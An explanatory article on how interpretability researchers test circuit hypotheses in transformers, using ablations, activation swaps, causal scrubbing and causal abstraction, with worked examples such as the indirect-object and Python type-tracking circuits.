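# Testing circuit hypotheses by swapping activations between contexts

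## What a circuit hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. One of its central ideas is the circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that is thought to produce a given behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which components form the circuit and what information each of them carries or computes. A researcher can identify the right components but be wrong about what they carry or compute.

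Circuit hypotheses are unusually open to experiment. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change every internal quantity of a neural network exactly, which they can't do with the weather, brains or economies. To test whether a component carries a certain piece of information, a researcher can overwrite that component mid-computation and check whether the model's output matches what the hypothesis predicts.

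### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in program code, short strings such as `+=`. It outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its first step turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and each layer adds something to them:

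vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Layers pass information to each other by reading from the stream and adding to it, and the stream itself does no processing.

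Attention heads move information from one token position to another. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. The head uses them to average the values, which contain the information itself, then applies a linear transformation and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

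The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer works on every position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream along its own direction. The activation of a neuron, head or any other component is the value it takes on a particular prompt.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's whole computation. The circuit's nodes are components, or units of representation inside them, and its edges are the routes along which information flows between nodes. Researchers choose how fine-grained the nodes are, from whole attention heads and MLP layers to single neurons.

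### Two prompts and three operations

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used very fine-grained nodes in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and the circuits are small enough to read. The team built 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, including one that requires it to remember a variable's type.

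In Python, programmers add items to a set with `.add` and append text to a string with `+=`. In outline, the two prompts look like this.

Prompt x:

```
current = set()
...
current
```

Prompt x′:

```
current = ""
...
current
```

The lines in between are identical. After the final `current`, the model should write `.add` on x and `+=` on x′. The last token is the same in both prompts, so information about the type has to reach that position from the first line, and in a transformer only attention can move information between positions. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that does this in two steps, through two attention heads.

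M(x) is the model's output on prompt x, and A(x) is the activation of some component A on that prompt. The simplest experiment replaces `set()` with `""` in x to get a new prompt x′, then compares M(x) with M(x′). If the answer changes from `.add` to `+=`, the first line affects the answer. But every mechanism that gets both prompts right passes this test, so passing is not evidence for one such circuit over another.

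An ablation leaves the prompt unchanged and replaces the activation of A with an uninformative value a, which gives M(x | A ← a). The value may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from another, randomly chosen prompt; Gao and colleagues use the average over the training data. If A carries the variable's type, the model should become worse at choosing between `.add` and `+=`. The hypothesis usually doesn't predict what the model will write instead. It might write whichever token is more common in Python, or something else. Researchers also ablate everything outside the proposed circuit to see whether the behaviour remains.

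The third operation inserts the component's activation from the other prompt:

M(x | A ← A(x′))

This is the model's output on x when component A has the activation it takes on x′. The researcher first runs the model on x′ (the source run) and stores A(x′). The researcher then runs the model on x (the base run), but replaces A(x) with the stored value and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, or swap. If A carries the type, the model should now write `+=`, even though `set()` is still in the first line of its prompt.

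When A(x) and A(x′) are equal, the swap does nothing, so a swap can only test information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that this makes the test more precise. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an ablation can disrupt the model's output by removing any of several facts: that the text is English, that it is about the Colosseum, or that it states a location. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language.

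If A is large enough, swapping it also flips the answer no matter which algorithm the model uses. For example, replacing the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer makes the output exactly M(x′), because the prediction depends on nothing else. A flip is therefore informative only to the extent that A is a small part of the model and the hypothesis picked out A, rather than its neighbours, beforehand.

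### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

People often object that these experiments push the model "out of distribution", into conditions its training did not prepare it for. The phrase can refer to two different situations.

Every circuit hypothesis comes with a task distribution, the set of prompts on which researchers found the circuit and usually test it. A prompt outside that set is an unusual input, such as one with hundreds of lines of comments between the first `current` and the last. The model may well fail on it, but because nobody has altered the model, every activation in the run is one that some prompt produces.

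The second situation is an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no natural prompt produces. Only an intervention can create one, though the prompts themselves may be ordinary. In the swap above, component A now carries "string", while the residual stream at the first line still contains the vector for `set()`, and any other component that registers the type still carries "set". Each of these activations comes from an ordinary run, but there may be no Python file that would produce them together.

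*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric version of the point. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One prompt puts the layer at (r, 0) and another puts it at (0, r). Both points are natural and lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first neuron's value from the first prompt with the second neuron's value from the second prompt gives (r, r), which is √2·r, or about 1.41r, from the centre and so outside the disc.

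Grant and colleagues prove that the same happens for nearly every shape, given enough swaps. The exception is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where each neuron can take any value in its range regardless of the others' values. In tests on real networks, three common intervention methods also moved activations further than natural activations differ from one another. They stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods, since the difference may not affect later layers. The danger is that the unnatural activations switch on a hidden pathway, a route through the network that natural prompts leave inactive.

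Averages have the same problem. Imagine a neuron that takes the value +1 when the variable is a set and −1 when it is a string. If sets and strings are equally common, its mean is 0, so a mean ablation gives the later layers a value that neither type of variable produces. Taking the replacement value from real data, whether as an average or as an activation from a single prompt, therefore does not guarantee a natural state. An "in-distribution ablation" is in distribution only to some degree. Heimersheim and Nanda claim that swaps between prompts tend to take the model less far out of distribution than zero or mean ablations do.

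Researchers can measure how far an intervention moves activations outside their natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this check for three kinds of intervention, including patching, on Google's language model Gemma 3. After the interventions, activation vectors had between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, and their cosine similarity to the originals (1 means the same direction) stayed above 0.99. For pairs of natural activations at the same positions, the middle 90 per cent of length ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11, and of cosine similarities from 0.997 to 1.000. The lengths are clearly within natural variation, but the cosines are a little less clear because 0.99 is below 0.997. Stronger evidence comes from a control in which the same interventions, made one token later, moved the activations about as far but had a markedly different effect on the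 model's expressed confidence. General disruption would not explain that difference.

### Where the swap came from

The operation comes from the study of causes in statistics, especially the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In this tradition, intervening on a variable means replacing whatever normally determines it with a constant and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Geiger and colleagues apply that definition to neural networks in their 2025 paper. Under this definition, an ablation and a swap are the same operation and differ only in where the constant comes from.

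In 2001, Pearl also distinguished between direct and indirect effects. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this distinction to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, treating neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, as aspirin is in the drug example. In one of their examples, given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1.

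To find how much of this change flows through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the nurse prompt and set the neuron to its value from the man prompt. This is written M(x | A ← A(x′)), where x is the nurse prompt and x′ is the man prompt. To measure the direct effect, they used the man prompt and kept the neuron at its value from the nurse prompt, written M(x′ | A ← A(x)). On a second set of sentences, whose pronouns could refer to either of two people, intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. Results like this show which heads contribute to an effect, but not what algorithm they carry out. Vig and colleagues also measured the size of the change without a predicted answer to compare it with.

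In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the predicted answer and the name "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their hypothesis was a four-line program that looks up how two words are related (every pug is a dog, for instance) and reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, could read off the word relation at 34 of the 36 places they examined, but this didn't show whether BERT used the information at any of them.

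The researchers swapped activations between pairs of examples and compared BERT's answers with the program's. They made about seven million swaps at the most promising location and found several groups of examples, the largest with 98 members, in which BERT's answer matched the program's for every pair. This is good evidence that the hypothesis holds for part of the data, so "partially" in the paper's title is accurate.

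Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a general procedure. State the algorithm as a small causal model (a high-level model), propose which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables, and test the proposal with swaps. Their illustration is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds two of them and holds the sum at some location L. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input, for which the answer is 6, and (4, 5, 6) as the source input, for which it is 15. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, then moving its activation across should give

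M((1, 2, 3) | L ← L((4, 5, 6))) = 4 + 5 + 3 = 12

Neither run gives 12 by itself. The answer combines information from both prompts. The swap in the Python example is a weaker test in this respect, because the source run already outputs `+=`. A component that carried only the finished choice of next token, with no information about types, would produce the same flip.

The swap goes by several names, including activation patching, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda). "Resample ablation" suggests removing information and "interchange intervention" suggests replacing it, and researchers who perform the same operation can want opposite results. Some want the behaviour to survive when they disrupt everything outside the circuit. Others want the answer to change to the one their hypothesis predicted. Either result can mislead. For example, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*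 (2026) examines swaps that reach the predicted answer through a pathway that natural inputs never activate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, asks for four kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Few hypotheses have all four, and the tests may disagree, which leaves open which result should persuade us that a circuit hypothesis is true.

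## The case for ablation and for swaps that should change nothing

A circuit hypothesis that attributes a behaviour to 26 of a model's 144 attention heads also implies that the other 118 contribute little to it. A swap that flips an answer shows only that the swapped component has an effect. To test the claim about the other 118, a researcher has to disrupt everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives.

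A test in which the model's answer should stay the same doesn't require researchers to predict a new one, and it is hard to pass by luck because most damage to a network worsens its performance. If a model still correctly predicts `.add` or `+=` on hundreds of prompts after a researcher has frozen nearly all of its neurons, the rest are probably enough for the task. A stricter version also swaps activations inside the circuit in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

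### What replaces the activation

Suppose a neuron takes the value 5 when the variable is a set and 3 when it is a string, and the two types are equally common. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. Mean ablation sets it to 4. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly chosen prompt, which is either 5 or 3. Optimal ablation sets it to whichever constant lets the ablated model perform best on average, which might be 4 or 4.6.

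All four cut the link between the neuron and the type in the current prompt. Zero ablation also removes the neuron's average activation of 4, which later layers may rely on as a fixed offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, and used mean ablation instead.

Mean and resample ablation take their replacement values from a reference set of prompts, so they preserve any information that all those prompts share. If every prompt in the set is Python code, the mean activation can still encode that the text is Python. Much of the disagreement about ablation is over which reference set to use.

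### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small became the template for later work. They gave the model unfinished text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56 logits. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

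Their proposed algorithm finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In the circuit, one group of heads detects at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. A second group carries that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the Name Movers, attend less to "John". The Name Movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. With several supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit includes 1.1 per cent of the total.

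Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the activations of all other heads with averages over sentences that contain three different names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to work out. The model can't do the task without its MLP layers, and they left these intact, so the experiment tests whether the circuit's heads are enough when the MLPs are also available.

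The study also found Backup Name Movers, heads that normally don't copy the name but start to when an experimenter ablates the regular Name Movers. An ablation therefore partly shows how the model behaves when damaged, which may differ from how it works when intact.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers run two main experiments on a circuit. They test sufficiency by ablating everything else and checking that the behaviour remains, and necessity by ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. Wang and colleagues set three criteria: faithfulness (the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model), completeness (it contains every component the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant).

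A common formula for faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, puts the circuit on a scale between the fully ablated model and the full one:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the average logit difference between the right and the wrong token. Suppose the full model prefers the right token by 4.0 logits, the fully ablated model by 0.5, and the circuit alone by 3.3. Then

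faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

To measure completeness, the same paper applies the formula to the model *without* the circuit. If that model's logit for the right token is still 0.85 higher than for the wrong one, the result is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.10. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on completeness.

The two scores can differ because of backups. A circuit that includes the regular Name Movers but not their backups may be highly faithful, since the regular heads normally produce the behaviour. But when a researcher removes that circuit, the backups take over and the behaviour partly survives, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit improved on a simpler one that was already faithful, though it still failed their hardest tests.

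A score also depends on which components the researcher leaves unablated. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same formula for circuits of MLP neurons, but the circuit-only run keeps every attention head and all the MLP neurons in the first 16 layers. The fully ablated run, which sets the zero point, keeps none of them. Part of the score therefore comes from components outside the proposed circuit, and even an empty circuit might score above zero.

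Researchers usually judge minimality by size, or by removing parts of the circuit to see whether anything changes. In practice the criteria conflict, and Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. They say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues use mean ablation to find their circuits. For each Python task, they search for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss at 0.15 when every other node is frozen at its average over the whole training data. A loss of 0.15 means giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. Before measuring the loss, they rescale and shift the pruned model's final logits, because pruning leaves its probabilities badly calibrated. They say they are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

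Their choice to use averages needed defending, because *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had objected that averages can push a model off its natural distribution in an unprincipled way, change measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may need. Resampling avoids much of these problems, because the component keeps its usual range of values and loses only the connection between those values and the current input.

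Gao and colleagues answer in an appendix that an unnatural value in an ablated node matters only if the circuit depends on that node. Even then, the unnatural value should hurt performance much more often than it helps. Mean ablation would then make circuits look worse than they are, or make their scores noisier, but would seldom make a bad circuit look good. Underrating a circuit is the safer error for someone who wants to trust a high score.

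This is a good argument that a wrong circuit is unlikely to pass by accident. It is weaker when researchers search for circuits, as Gao and colleagues do, by adjusting the set of retained nodes over many steps to get the best score under mean ablation. Even if nearly all unnatural states are harmful, an optimiser may find the few that help. How often wrong circuits pass such tests is an empirical question.

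The complaint about lost variation applies, for example, when one head backs up another. Suppose one head carries the variable's type, and a second head takes over only when the first gives no clear signal. Freezing the first head at its mean removes its signal, so the second takes over and the first appears irrelevant. Resampling would expose the mistake, because the first head would then supply the wrong type on many prompts. A necessity test would also expose it, because if the proposed circuit contains only the second head, removing that head from the intact model would not hurt performance. Gao and colleagues ran necessity tests for this reason and found that removing the circuits severely damaged performance. They say this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

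They also argue against the alternative, patching between the two prompts of a pair. Their circuit for tracking a variable's type works in two steps. First, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name, `current`, to the position of `set()` or `""`, which labels the type there with that name. Then, at the end of the prompt, a head in layer 6 uses the name `current` to find the position with that label and copies the type from there.

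The two prompts in a pair differ in the type but share the variable name. At the definition, the layer-4 head therefore writes the same label in both, so replacing its output with the output from the partner prompt changes nothing. A search that uses these swaps can drop the head without hurting the circuit's score, although the model could not find the type without it. Mean ablation forces the search to keep the head, because an average over all the training data doesn't contain the label `current`. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching within pairs made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits.

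Swapping between prompts with different variable names would also expose the missing step. For example, we could insert the layer-4 output from a source prompt that begins with `total = set()` into the run on `current = set()`. The type is the same in both, but the label at the definition is now `total`. The layer-6 head should then fail to find the definition of `current`, and the model should assign less probability to `.add`. This test requires different names. If every prompt uses `current`, as in one version of the task, even inserting the output from a random prompt, or the average over all prompts, would leave the label in place.

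So the problem is the reference set. Resampling from prompts with many variable names would work as well here as averaging over the training data. Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences similarly removed what all IOI sentences have in common.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests both whether the components outside a circuit matter and what the components inside it carry, while ablating everything outside the circuit tests only the first. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of the algorithm and matches each step to a part of the network. If a component carries only the answer to a certain question, its activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input that has the same answer. If a component plays no part, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input. The procedure makes all these replacements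 at once and measures how much performance remains.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D answers yes if either check succeeds, and C is irrelevant. Here is one round, with numbers chosen for this example.

1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 1, 7). The right answer is yes, because 5 is greater than 3.
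2. Start from the output. D should carry "yes", so draw another input for which D should carry "yes", say (2, 6, 0). This input now determines what A and B should carry.
3. A should carry "no", because 2 is not greater than 3. Draw an input with the same answer at A, say (1, 9, 4). Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 1 and take the other two from a random input, (3, 5, 8). Compute A on (1, 5, 8).
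4. B should carry "yes", because 6 is greater than 3. Draw (0, 8, 2), keep the 8, and take the other numbers from another random input, (6, 0, 2). Compute B on (6, 8, 2).
5. C may carry anything, so compute it on a random input such as (7, 7, 1).
6. Feed the three activations into D and compare the network's answer with the right answer for (5, 1, 7).

No activations from the original input remain in the network, but the answer should still be yes. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and compares the average loss with that of the unmodified network.

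A wrong hypothesis should lower performance. Suppose the researcher had left out B and claimed that A alone determines the output. For (1, 6, 0), the correct output is "yes" because of the 6. The procedure would now keep A at "no" and replace B's activation with the one from a random input. Whenever the second number of that input is 3 or less, the network outputs "no" and the loss goes up.

In the Python circuit, swapping the layer-4 head's output at the definition between any prompts with the same variable name should change nothing, whatever the type. The same should be true of the layer-6 head's output at the end for any prompts with the same type, whatever the name. A component that carried an unexpected mixture of name and type would fail one of these tests, even if it did well when everything else was ablated.

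Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They used a scale where 100 per cent is the original performance and 0 per cent is the result of shuffling the correct labels. Two partial versions of their hypothesis scored 88 and 84 per cent, and the full version scored 72 per cent. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, here up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so it can fail in more ways.

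The second case is a better argument for the method. Induction heads continue repeated text, so after "A B … A" they predict B. In the usual account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head looks for a mark that matches the current token. Under swaps that should change nothing if this account is right, a two-layer model kept only 35 per cent of its performance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow more information from the first layer to reach it, and treat three first-layer heads separately. Under the revised hypothesis, the model kept 86 per cent. An ablation could have confirmed that induction heads matter, but not shown how much the usual account leaves out.

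### Objections and replies

The average loss can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model should add up a list of numbers but its total is always 2 too high, and the last number is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A researcher wrongly claims that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number with +1 or −1 at random. In half the cases the number stays the same, and the error remains 2. In a quarter, +1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes +1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

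The problem is visible in the loss on each example. A worst-case version of the test, in which an adversary chooses the most damaging replacements that the hypothesis permits, also reveals it. In this example the adversary would always insert +1 in place of −1, and the error would double. Redwood Research suggests a related approach, in which the adversary may add details to the hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. However, a worst-case test can reject a nearly correct hypothesis because of a single bad replacement, and its result is less informative about how wrong the hypothesis is.

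Heads that work against a behaviour can cause the same kind of error. The IOI circuit has heads that push the model away from the correct name. If a researcher leaves such heads out of the hypothesis, scrubbing removes their influence and raises performance, which can hide a loss elsewhere. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every set in the test prompts is named `seen` and every string `text`, a head that carries the name will look like a head that carries the type.

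Other critics find the method too strict. An early commenter on the post worried that it sets the bar too high for calling something a circuit. One answer is that the researcher chose the hypothesis, which implies that each of these replacements is harmless, so if performance drops, some part of the claim is false. That is right, but it leaves open what to do with a score of 50 per cent. One of the method's developers admitted some months later to not knowing what such numbers mean. Redwood Research also concedes that scrubbing is applied inconsistently, since it permits a replacement only if two inputs match exactly under the hypothesis, while in practice the researchers accept hypotheses that lose some performance.

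Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later judged this to be by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He also wrote that the results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, because he no longer expected faithful explanations of anything but toy models. He thought few people used the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another reason may be that the number of paths through a network, and therefore the computation required, can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

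One commenter asked why the method doesn't also include replacements that should change the answer. The reply was that these may take the model so far off its usual distribution that a correct hypothesis fails. This is perhaps the best reason to prefer swaps that should change nothing. If the hypothesis is right, they keep the information the model uses consistent throughout. But this protection is incomplete, because a run assembled from 51 inputs is also unnatural, and its pieces may conflict in some way the hypothesis doesn't mention.

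Gao and colleagues accept causal scrubbing as the standard and say that their circuits do not fully meet it. They divide it into two conditions. The first is that values with the same claimed meaning must be interchangeable, which they tested by forcing each node in a circuit to take one of only two values. This worked for some tasks but not consistently, and some nodes clearly need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes between no list, a list, and a nested list. The second condition is that setting an irrelevant node to any value it takes in the training data must make no difference. In early experiments, this condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They conclude that full confidence in their circuits would require some variant of scrubbing.

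### How much the score depends on the ablation

By 2024 several published circuits had faithfulness scores, but the scores were not comparable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit, which had kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference in the original test. That figure is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, without the subtraction in the formula above.

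Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole heads. Ablating the connections between heads instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific token positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when an ablation removes components that reduce this preference.

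The result also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average to 288. In the real data, some prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. A good average therefore does not show that the circuit matches the model on a typical prompt.

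Miller and colleagues found the cause of one disagreement in a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. One connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, because whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the type of ablation, three automatic search methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

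In the same year, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three formal tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
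- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than a randomly added one.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

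The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that did very slightly worse than the model on every prompt would therefore fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real difference.

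The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. The circuits therefore included connections that matter to each task, along with some that contribute little.

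Practice has changed in response. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results from several types of ablation instead of just one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and each outperforms all 100. That rules out chance, but a circuit with several wrong components could pass the same test.

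Faithfulness scores still depend on the type of ablation. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers less well on new prompts. Among edited versions of the greater-than circuit, this happened in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resampling and 53.4 per cent with zero ablation. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when they compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, where the rates were 3.9 per cent and 33.9 per cent. Resampling did best in most comparisons, but Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit in each pair was better, which gives it an advantage.

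## The case for swaps that should produce a predicted new answer

A circuit can score well under every type of ablation even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts compute. The faithfulness score depends only on which components remain. If two researchers name the same 26 attention heads but disagree about what they do, their circuits get the same score.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. When experimenters briefly silence a region of a zebra finch's brain, its song immediately gets worse. If the same region is permanently damaged, the song gets worse but later recovers. Neither experiment shows what the region does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then choose an intervention for which competing accounts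 predict different results. Swaps suit this purpose well because researchers can use a hypothesis about what a component carries to predict the exact answer the model should give after the swap.

### The same swap in a program and in a network

Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues set out in full in 2025, makes these predictions exact. As before, the researcher writes a high-level model, here a small program, and matches its variables to parts of the network. These parts must not overlap, and some of the network can be left unmatched.

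To translate activations into values, the researcher runs the network and the program on the same inputs and pairs each activation with the value the program computes. This step can already refute the hypothesis, because if two inputs produce the same activation but different values in the program, that part of the network can't be carrying that variable.

The main requirement is that a swap in the program and the matching swap in the network give the same answer. For a variable S that the researcher has assigned to location L,

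M(b | L ← L(s)) = H(b | S ← S(s))

The left side is the swap in the network M, with base input b and source input s. The right side is the program H run on b, with S set to the value it has on s. The full definition also requires the program's other variables to agree with the network, and covers swaps of several variables at once, but experiments usually compare only the final answers.

In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, here the digits x, y and z, the program is:

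```
S = x + y
answer = S + z
```

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source. The hypothesis is exactly right only if the network matches the program on all of them. In about 84 per cent of the pairs, the program predicts a number that neither run gives by itself. In the rest, either x + y is the same in both inputs, so the swap should change nothing, or z is the same, so the network should give the source's answer.

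Researchers can calculate the program's answer to a swap in advance, but they have to run the network to learn its answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses this point and gives an example in which the two answers differ, which rules out the proposed mapping.

### Choosing the inputs

The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), from the original illustration of this method, are a poor choice because the answer after the swap is 12 whether L carries x + y (4 + 5 + 3), y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z (4 + 2 + 6). Every number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so moving any two across adds 6.

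With (4, 7, 9) as the source, each of these hypotheses predicts a different number:

| What L carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y | 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
| z | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| x + y | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 |
| x + z | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| y + z | 1 + 7 + 9 = 17 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 |

The first and last rows show the answers that the base and source runs give without a swap. If L has no influence, the network keeps the base run's answer, 6. If L holds the finished sum, or so much of the computation that later layers only have to read it out, the network copies the source run's answer, 20. The network can reach 14 only by combining information from both inputs as the program specifies, which makes a combined answer the most informative result a swap can give.

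Getting the predicted answer does not rule out every rival hypothesis. A network that stores x and y separately in L, without adding them, would also give 14. To test for this, a researcher can look for a smaller part of L that carries only x, since swapping that part should give 9. Finding no such part strengthens the case that L holds the sum, though the search may have missed it.

A swap can produce a new answer even in a model with only two possible answers. In the main example of their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues use a network that receives four shapes and answers "true" if the first pair and the last pair both match or both don't. It answers "false" on (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, and on (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where only the second does. If one part of the network carries the comparison of the second pair, copying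 that part's activations from the second run into the first should give "true", which neither run gives on its own. The network passes this test and all the others, as expected, because its designers chose the weights by hand to implement the program.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. They then tested seven programs, one for each row of the table except the first, at each of the model's 12 layers. They chose what to swap using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space that, when swapped, make the model's output match a program's.

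Up to layer 4, swapping x, y or z separately produced the predicted answer. By layer 11, only the program that treats the whole sum as one variable still worked. Between those layers, each of the three partial sums fitted only some of the time, and x + y fitted most often. So even with a search that tries to make the hypothesis succeed, adding two numbers and then the third, as most people would, did not fully describe any layer.

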